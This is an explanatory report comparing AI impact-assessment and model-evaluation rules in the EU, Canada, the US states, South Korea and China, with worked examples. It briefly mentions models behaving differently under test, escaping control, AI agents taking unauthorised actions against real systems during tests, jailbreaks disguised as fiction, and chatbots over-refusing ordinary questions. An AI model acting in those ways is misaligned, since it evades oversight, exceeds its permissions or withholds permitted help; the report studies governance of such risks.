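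The last item concerns what the city will do after harm occurs. Human oversight is the only preventive measure on the list. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the city must abandon its plan. Under the article, a city could forecast many wrongful refusals, describe a well-run complaints office and still start using the scores, although discrimination or privacy law might prevent it.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has made. A city that relies on another city's assessment avoids repeating the work, but if its caseworkers have twice as many files to read, the other city's description of human oversight would be wrong for it. The deployer must update the assessment when it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed. There is no fixed date for a review, so a deployer that never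 checks for changes may never find a reason to update.

### The authority, the public and the privacy assessment

Once the assessment is complete, the city must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template, but it does not have to wait for approval. The penalty for skipping the assessment is unclear. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the breaches that can bring the same fines providers face, and the list includes the deployer's general duties in Article 26 but not the assessment duty in Article 27. Any penalty therefore depends on national law.

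The public sees less of the assessment than the authority does. Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database, and under the European Commission's *Annex 8* the entry includes a summary of the assessment's findings. The list in Statewatch's *Annex II* also includes a summary of the data protection impact assessment, where the deployer had to make one. Police, migration and border authorities use a section closed to the public and leave out the summaries. Private banks have no duty to register, so a customer whose credit score comes from an AI system may never see a summary.

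Many deployers must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In it, the city would describe which personal data the scorer uses and why, who can see the data and how they are protected. Much of this also belongs in the fundamental rights assessment. The original Act required that assessment to "complement" the data protection one but did not explain how. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law that also delayed the duties, allows the city to copy the shared parts across or refer to them.

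Some industry groups wanted to go further and remove the fundamental rights assessment, according to *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group. ECNL welcomed the decision to keep the assessment and had itself recommended cross-references. It objected to relying on the privacy assessment alone because deployers do not publish it and because, in practice, it does not cover fundamental rights comprehensively. Even a faultless privacy assessment by the city could omit eligible people who give up after a refusal, because their loss does not come from misuse of their data.

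The privacy assessment is stricter in one respect, because the GDPR requires organisations to consult the data protection authority about a high risk and Article 27 has no equivalent duty.

### The draft template

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, must write a questionnaire for these assessments. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already proposed key elements for a model template when the official draft appeared on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and its questions follow the six items that Article 27 requires an assessment to cover. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must make an assessment, when,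 and how it relates to the provider's duties.

Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also plans a trial in which deployers apply the template to one of their own systems. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer, and if too many did, the AI Office would select a balance of uses, countries and sizes of organisation. The trial should show whether a small town can answer the questions with its existing staff. It will be a weaker test of whether the answers accurately describe what happens to applicants, because only deployers were invited.

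The template's wording matters because deployers must use the final version, which the Commission plans to turn into an online tool. Metcalf and colleagues argued that an "impact" is whatever institutions agree to measure, and the template will determine much of what is measured in Europe. If it requires the number of applicants the scorer will affect but not the number who abandon their claims, most cities will probably count only the applicants.

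### Canada's scored questionnaire

The EU's assessment is a description. Canada's produces a number, and the number determines what a department must do next.

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive binds most federal departments when they use a system to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. It does not cover companies, provinces or cities. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use, publish the results on the government's open data portal, and update them if the system's functions or scope change.

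A recent version of the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. They include, for example, whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable and how long the effects of a decision last. The mitigation questions cover whom the department has consulted and what it has done about data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

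Each answer carries points. The points for risk add up to the raw impact score, *R*, and those for mitigation add up to a separate score, *M*. If *M* is below 80 per cent of its maximum, the final score is *R*. If *M* is 80 per cent of its maximum or more, the department deducts 15 per cent, so the final score is 0.85 × *R*. The final score, as a percentage of the highest possible raw score, determines the impact level.

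| Level | Score | Expected effect of decisions | Expert review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | None required | The system may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert or review body | The system may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert or review body | A person must make it |
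| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person must make it |

Other requirements also become more demanding at higher levels, including staff training and the explanation that a refused applicant receives. The directive as first issued required the department's most senior official to approve level III systems and the Treasury Board to approve level IV systems.

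Suppose a federal department wants to score benefit claims. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the risk questions carry at most 200 points and the mitigation questions at most 50. The system gets 110 points for risk, or 55 per cent, which would put it at level III. The department earns 40 points for mitigation, 80 per cent of the maximum, so it deducts 16.5 points from the risk score. The final score is 93.5, or about 47 per cent, which puts the system at level II.

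With 39 points for mitigation, the department would get no deduction and the system would stay at level III. One point therefore determines whether a person must make the final decision to refuse a claim. That point could come from better privacy protection, which would not help an eligible claimant with a wrongly low score. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, however, and a system with a raw score of 60 per cent would stay at level III whatever the department did.

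The department answers the questions itself and knows which answers earn points, so it has a reason to score itself leniently near a threshold. Still, Canada's rule has an advantage over Article 27 because a high score automatically triggers specific safeguards, without anyone in the department having to be persuaded that they are worthwhile. The department also publishes its answers, so outsiders can work out how it reached its level.

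### US federal agencies and the duty to stop

In the United States, the main duties on federal agencies come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum requires agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles, but it keeps minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

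AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding applications for federal benefits and detecting benefit fraud. An agency official can rebut the presumption in writing, for example by arguing that a score is only one of many things a caseworker considers. The agency must then publish a summary of the official's decision and the justification for it.

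Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected results in the real world. If the supplier refuses to hand over its code or data, the agency can query the system and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test cases and ask for the results. Article 27 does not require a European city to do either.

The agency must also write an impact assessment with at least these contents:

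- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process
- the quality of the data and their fitness for the purpose
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the measures planned against them
- a schedule for reassessment
- costs and expected savings
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

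The comparison with the existing process resembles the with-and-without comparison in environmental law. It can favour an AI system. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 6 per cent of eligible claimants without the scores and 4 per cent with them, the scores may be worth having despite their errors. The signature also matters because it ties the decision to a particular person. In the EU, the city makes the assessment as an institution, and no official has to sign for the remaining risk.

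Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for security problems, declining performance and possible violations of civil rights law. It must train the people who use it and, where appropriate, give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This is the strongest consequence in the deployer assessment rules described here, but it depends mainly on whether the agency has completed the required steps. OMB sets no maximum error rate. Agencies must also have a plan for suspending AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate.

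Agencies can avoid the practices through waivers or an exemption for pilots. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in size and length, the chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The pilot exemption would be easier to abuse, because the memorandum sets no maximum size or length and an agency could keep extending a pilot.

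### Colorado's repeal

Colorado tried to put a similar duty on private companies. Its 2024 AI Act would have covered the supermarket chain's CV ranker, which Article 27 leaves out. The Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and performance metrics, analyse the known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and set out the steps taken against them. The state's attorney general could ask to see the assessments. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

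No company ever had to complete an impact assessment under Colorado's original AI law. The legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 and then replaced the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new statute, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law requires companies to tell people before using automated technology that materially influences an important decision, such as one on a job, a loan or medical care. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the technology's part in it. The person can have incorrect personal data corrected and can ask for a human review, to the extent "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and may not simply defer to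 the system. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Supporters of the change thought the 2024 law was too burdensome for companies. Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" even as he signed it, and industry opposed it throughout. The Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored both laws. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time". The new bill passed both chambers by overwhelming majorities. xAI's lawsuit added pressure. The company argued that the 2024 law violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the federal Department of Justice moved to join the case.

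Another argument for the new approach is that an explanation lets a rejected applicant point out errors in the system's data, such as wrong employment dates, whereas an impact assessment can sit in a company's files without helping anyone.

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected to the legislature's removal of the risk management programmes, the impact assessments, the reports to the attorney general and the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also criticised the exemptions for many of the industries most likely to use such technology, and the lack of any right for individuals to sue under the law. The complaint about lawsuits also applies to the old law, which left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

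The complaint about assessments is stronger. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply to the supermarket chain, and its system selects 80 men (20 per cent) and 48 women (12 per cent) for interview. Each of the 352 rejected women can ask for an explanation, correct her data and request a review. But their notices do not have to mention the gap, and the law does not require the company to correct a score that the system has generated. The company would probably have found the gap if it had properly carried out the annual assessment required by the 2024 law. If it had found that the system was discriminating, it would have had to tell the attorney general within 90 days, but not the applicants. The 2024 law would therefore have helped them only if the company or the attorney general had acted on the finding.

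Colorado could have combined the two approaches. The 2024 law already required notices and gave people the right to correct data and to appeal, so the 2026 change mainly removed the duty to look for patterns that no individual can see.

### Two voluntary methods

An organisation that has no legal duty to assess impact, or finds its duty too vague, can use a published method. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted one called HUDERIA in November 2024. HUDERIA supports the Council's treaty on AI. Countries that join the treaty must manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can use another method to do so.

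HUDERIA begins with a context analysis, in which the assessor looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, design and place of use and decides whether a full assessment is needed. The assessor then identifies the people who may be affected and plans how to involve them. In the assessment itself, the assessor rates each possible harm by its scale, the number of people it affects, its reversibility and its likelihood. Finally, the assessor plans how to avoid or reduce the harms and, where this fails, how to restore or compensate the people harmed. The assessor repeats the process as the system or its surroundings change.

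For the benefits scorer, this could change the city's priorities. A late payment might affect thousands of people but is easy to put right. A family that loses its flat after a wrongful refusal may never get it back, so the city might deal with that risk first even if it expects only a few cases.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, advises organisations on their internal procedures for impact assessment. It covers when to make an assessment, who should make and approve it, how to record the system's data, model and place of use, and how to consider benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. Because it contains guidance but no requirements, organisations cannot be certified against it. They can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, and the two standards can be used together. A supermarket chain could use ISO/IEC 42005 to assess the CV ranker and still decide that the risk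 to applicants was acceptable.

### Affected people and publication

In 2018, Reisman and colleagues wanted the public to be able to comment on and challenge an assessment before an agency committed to a system. None of the binding rules requires that much.

| Instrument | Part played by affected people | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27, EU | Deployers "could" involve them, according to a recital | A summary, for most public authorities; nothing for private banks and insurers |
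| Canada's directive | Consultation earns mitigation points | The completed questionnaire, and the expert review or a summary of it |
| M-25-21, US | Agencies must offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate | An inventory of AI uses, and summaries of waivers and rebutted presumptions |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Notice, correction and appeal, but no say in the assessment | A general statement on the company's website |
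| Colorado, 2026 | Notice, correction and human review | No assessment exists |
| HUDERIA | Involving them is one of the main steps | Up to whoever uses the method |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation considers whom to consult | Up to the organisation |

Canada requires the most publication, while HUDERIA provides for the most participation but is not binding. In the EU, participation is only advised. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an unofficial note for EU-funded researchers, has a section on it. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have also published a guide. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, it aims to make the assessments a meaningful part of governance instead of a formality.

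Consultation takes time, and the people who turn up may not be typical of those affected. For the benefits scorer, it could still give the city information it has no other way to get. The city's records show refusals and appeals, but not why someone stopped applying. An advice centre that helps claimants with their forms would probably know.

A city that must publish its forecast of wrongful refusals has a reason to understate them, much as Coglianese and Lazer's firm preferred not to do a study that could lead to expensive orders. The city might be franker in a confidential report to the authority, but that report would help applicants only if the authority had the staff to read it and the power to act on it. Article 27 does not require the authority to read the report or act on it.

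## Evaluation duties on developers of general-purpose models

The company that sells the city its benefits scorer may have built it by adapting a general-purpose model from a large developer to read applications. The company can measure how often the scorer wrongly gives eligible people low scores, and the city can forecast what happens to those people. But neither has much reason to ask whether the same model could help someone break into the city's computers.

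*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the law may need duties specific to models. Training determines what a model can do, and every system built on the model inherits those abilities, but no single application reveals them all. Only the model's provider, which most of these laws call the developer, can examine the model before anyone builds on it.

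Developers also have to test general-purpose models differently. The benefits company could test its scorer on past applications and count the mistakes. But a general-purpose model has no fixed group of users, and the events that worry lawmakers most, such as a chemical attack planned with a model's help, are too rare to count in past records. Developers therefore test for dangerous capabilities, for example by giving the model hacking tasks.

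### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers cannot pick out these models by purpose, so they mostly use the amount of computation that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, and *D* the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion fragments, takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

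A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would fall under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning its effects could reach across the EU. Basic duties on documentation and copyright start at about 10²³. The laws of California, New York and Illinois would not cover the same model, because they start at 10²⁶. Those laws also count later training, so they would cover a developer that spent 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ on improving it.

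*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true figures were probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used.

A threshold based on computation is easy to apply, but computation is only a proxy for danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that rules for the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and by letting a developer above it argue that its model poses none. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to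 the definitions each year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

The three states impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train the world's most capable model and have to publish only a short report covering details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

### Article 55

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model as a hostile user would, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as part of a novel. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties have applied to new models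 since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

Article 55 requires developers to test their models, but it doesn't specify which tests to use or what counts as a pass. It also lets developers do all the evaluation themselves. According to CSIS, EU lawmakers kept the wording broad because the technology was so new, and left the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

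### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the chapter begins by writing a framework that describes how it will manage these risks, and gives the framework to the AI Office.

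The developer then identifies each model's risks. These must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, and describe how each could lead to harm.

The developer then sets acceptance criteria for each risk, normally as tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain why staying within these criteria keeps the risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. For example, a developer might think that a model able to complete 50 of its 100 hacking tasks could let an amateur attack a hospital. If it sets the tier at 50 and the margin at 5, it treats any score of 45 or more as a warning.

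The evaluation has to measure what the model can do when someone tries hard. In a first test, the model completes 41 tasks. With better software tools and several attempts at each task, as a determined attacker would have, it completes 48. A developer that stopped after the first test would have concluded that the model was safely below the line. The Code therefore requires developers to make serious efforts to draw out a model's abilities and to consider that it may behave differently under test. The developer combines the scores with other evidence, such as what is known about real attackers, to estimate the risk.

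The developer then decides whether to proceed. A score of 48 falls inside the margin, so the developer cannot simply release the model. It could block hacking requests, watch for suspicious accounts and assess the risk again with those safeguards in place. If the risk is still unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, it must hold the model back or restrict it.

Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model with the test results and its reasons for going ahead. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, though the developer can get a short extension if it supplies an interim version. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk.

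### When outsiders must evaluate the model

The Code goes further than Article 55 by requiring qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the developer's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. According to CSIS, a developer may do without independent evaluators if the model is similar to an existing one that has already proved safe enough, or if the developer cannot find suitable experts.

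The exception for similar models avoids repeating work on minor updates. The exception for missing experts is more of a problem, because experts are likely to be scarcest for the newest and least understood risks. The Code reduces this problem by requiring the developer to search for experts early and to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. In the hacking example, the developer might use a margin of 10 tasks instead of 5.

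Even with these exceptions, the rule was heavily disputed. Companies said it went beyond the AI Act. They read Article 55 correctly, but signing the Code is voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the drafting group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

### What a signature proves

Signing the Code commits a developer to following it but does not prove that the developer complies with the law. A developer that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission has assessed the Code as adequate for this purpose and said it would concentrate on checking whether signatories follow it. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard.

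A developer that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. It could, for instance, rely entirely on internal evaluators if it persuaded the Commission that their work was good enough.

The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

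### California's SB 53

California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), in force since January 2026, concentrates on disclosure. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

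A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of outside evaluators. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators meets the last requirement by disclosing that.

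The law also covers models that the public cannot yet use. A developer may run a new model internally for months to write software or help with research, and a model that gets around its controls could do damage there too. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026, two developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems during tests. In California, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential. The word "any" suggests that a developer with no new assessment would have nothing to send.

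SB 53 does not require any particular test. A test becomes compulsory when the developer includes it in its framework, because the state can then penalise the developer for skipping it. If the framework in the hacking example barred the release of any model that completed 45 or more tasks, the developer would break the law by releasing one that completed 48. The developer could raise the limit to 60 if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

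SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The staff who ran the tests are best placed to notice a misleading summary, and the law protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report violations.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of disaster. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that it also cut the maximum penalties by 90% and delayed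 enforcement until January 2027.

New York's statute, as published by the State Senate, requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California's requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. Morrison Foerster describes the two states' required frameworks as identical, but this slight difference could help a regulator object to a framework that mentions a threshold without giving it.

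New York's RAISE Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the system, funded by the large developers. These developers send the office their summaries on internal use every quarter, unless it agrees to a different schedule. The office can adopt further reporting and publication rules, so New York's disclosure duties may become more demanding without a new law. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers.

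### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies responsible for very large AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people.

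This duty to assess risk and report to the government is more direct than California's duty to publish and follow a framework. But the Act does not prescribe adversarial testing or any other kind of model evaluation. The penalties are also small. A company that ignores a ministry order to correct a breach faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

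### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

In the United States, proposals to require outside checks failed repeatedly before Illinois enacted one. CSIS reports that legislators added such a duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and that New York dropped one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers.

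Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's law. From January 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general and emergency agency also receive the redacted copy.

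The audit covers compliance with the law, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework, but does not require a new evaluation of the model. If the model completes 48 hacking tasks, the auditor can confirm that the developer followed its framework whether the framework sets the limit at 50 or 80. A good auditor might still discover that the developer had recorded only the first score of 41, which readers could not learn from the published summary.

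It is uncertain who will do this work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. An auditor paid a fixed fee still depends on the developer for next year's contract.

California has begun to build a supply of AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to draw up criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. The law expressly makes using one voluntary for developers, but an audit that follows the state's standards can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The news service MLex (2026) sees the two laws as a first step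 towards compulsory audits.

A New York bill from May 2026 would require annual outside checks, and from 2029 developers could use only state-accredited verifiers (New York State Senate, 2026). Verifiers would also have to point out where a framework was too vague to check, a problem the Illinois audit does not expressly address.

### Testing, disclosure and the price of a breach

The duties differ most in whether a developer has to test at all.

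| Rules | Duty to test | Outside check | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55, EU | Yes, by state-of-the-art methods | Not required | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Code of Practice, EU (signatories) | Yes, for each systemic risk | Required, with two exceptions | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| SB 53, California | Only as the developer's framework provides | Disclose whether outsiders took part | The public, in summary; the state, for internal use |
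| RAISE Act, New York | Only as the developer's framework provides | Disclose whether outsiders took part | The public, in summary; the state, for internal use |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Only as the developer's framework provides | Annual audit of compliance | The public, in summary; the state, for internal use |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | Must assess risk; no test prescribed | Not required | The science ministry |

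Testing by the US federal government does not fill the gap, because developers take part voluntarily.

Penalties also affect how effective a framework is. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm acts on a bad result if doing so costs less than the expected penalty. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of $10 billion a year and would lose $50 million by holding back a model until it has better safeguards. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not change the decision even if the penalty were certain. In New York and Illinois the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's maximum is the same as for high-risk systems, and 3 per cent of this company's turnover is $300 million. That would be enough to make the company hold back the model if it saw more than a one-in-six chance of receiving the full fine. Bad publicity and lawsuits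 could make any of these violations more expensive.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Every one of these regimes lets the developer decide, at least at first, how much risk is acceptable. Developers can reasonably argue for this because they train the models, see the early results and employ many of the people who know how to test for dangerous abilities. Testing methods also change quickly. If a legislature had written the 100 hacking tasks into law, it might have found two years later that every new model completed them all, or that attackers had moved on to other techniques. According to CSIS, companies prefer flexible rules that let them make decisions suited to their own products and business models. Coglianese and Lazer's theory supports some flexibility here, because results are hard to measure and the technology is unstable.

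Critics answer that a company that writes its own criteria can always meet them. It can set a limit well above its next model's likely score, describe the limit so vaguely that no result would breach it, or raise it when a model gets too close. The American laws may even encourage this, because a developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework, and a cautious lawyer would therefore advise it to promise as little as possible. Competition also discourages strict limits, since a developer that sets one may have to delay a model while a rival with a looser limit releases its own.

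Outside evaluators and auditors can stop a developer from reporting 41 when the true score is 48, which is the concern behind Bengio's remark about homework. But they need someone to give them a standard before they can judge whether 50 was the right limit.

The developers' argument that they know their models best is also much stronger for choosing the tests than for setting the limit. An engineer may know better than any official how likely a model is to help an attacker, but that gives the engineer no special authority to decide how much danger other people should live with, especially when most of them are not customers and get none of the profit. In aviation, regulators set the limit. Under their guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure is tolerable only if it is expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers work out how to show that a design meets that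 figure.

This would be hard to copy for AI at present. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. A developer told to keep the annual chance of a disaster below one in a million could produce a calculation, but a regulator would have little evidence to check it against. The state could instead set limits on capabilities, for example by banning the release of any model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon unless specified safeguards are in place. Developers could keep control of the test methods, but they could no longer move the limit when a product was ready for sale.

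The American laws do not go that far. They define how large a catastrophe must be, but not how much risk of one is acceptable. If a developer estimated that its model had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that killed 1,000 people, the expected toll would be one death a year. One company might accept that risk and another might not, and each could lawfully release the model if its own framework allowed it.

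In the EU, the developer first judges whether a model's risks are acceptable, and it must justify its criteria to the AI Office. The Commission can also do its own evaluation and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. How much these powers restrain developers will depend on whether the Commission has staff who can challenge their reasoning. Those staff would also need their own view of how much risk is too much, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit.

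## Testing by governments

A regulator that doubts a developer's account of a model can run its own tests. In the hacking example, government testers could repeat the 100 tasks to see whether the model completes 41 or 48, or use harder tasks based on secret records of real attacks. China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU have arrangements for public authorities to test or check models. They differ in whether a developer can refuse, and only China has published numerical pass marks.

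### China's question banks

Before a company offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it must complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. This duty comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other bodies issued in 2023. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the technical document TC260-003 set a clear standard for the assessment in early 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then turned this document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which kept the main figures and took effect on 1 November 2025.

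The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But it is intended partly to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get its service accepted.

The provider normally does the assessment and writes the questions. It needs three question banks, which it must update at least once a month:

- at least 2,000 questions to test whether the model's answers are safe
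- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer
- at least 500 questions that the model should answer

People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions chosen at random from the first bank, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000 from the same bank. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be safe in each check. The provider also draws at least 300 questions from each of the other banks. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 90 per cent mark is in the main text and applies to the model's output before any filter removes bad answers. The refusal marks are in an appendix of reference methods.

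Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot, and the software check agrees with the human one.

| Test | Questions | Needed to pass | Cautious version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 915 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 291 | 282 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 | 24 | 12 |
| Result | | | Fail | Fail |

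The cautious version of the chatbot fails because it refuses too many ordinary questions. The company loosens it, and the new version answers three more forbidden questions than allowed. Without the limit on unnecessary refusals, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely sensitive.

### What China tests for

An answer is unsafe if it contains any of 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting separatism, terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or ethnicity. The others include breaches of copyright and privacy, defamation, danger to people's health, and seriously inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

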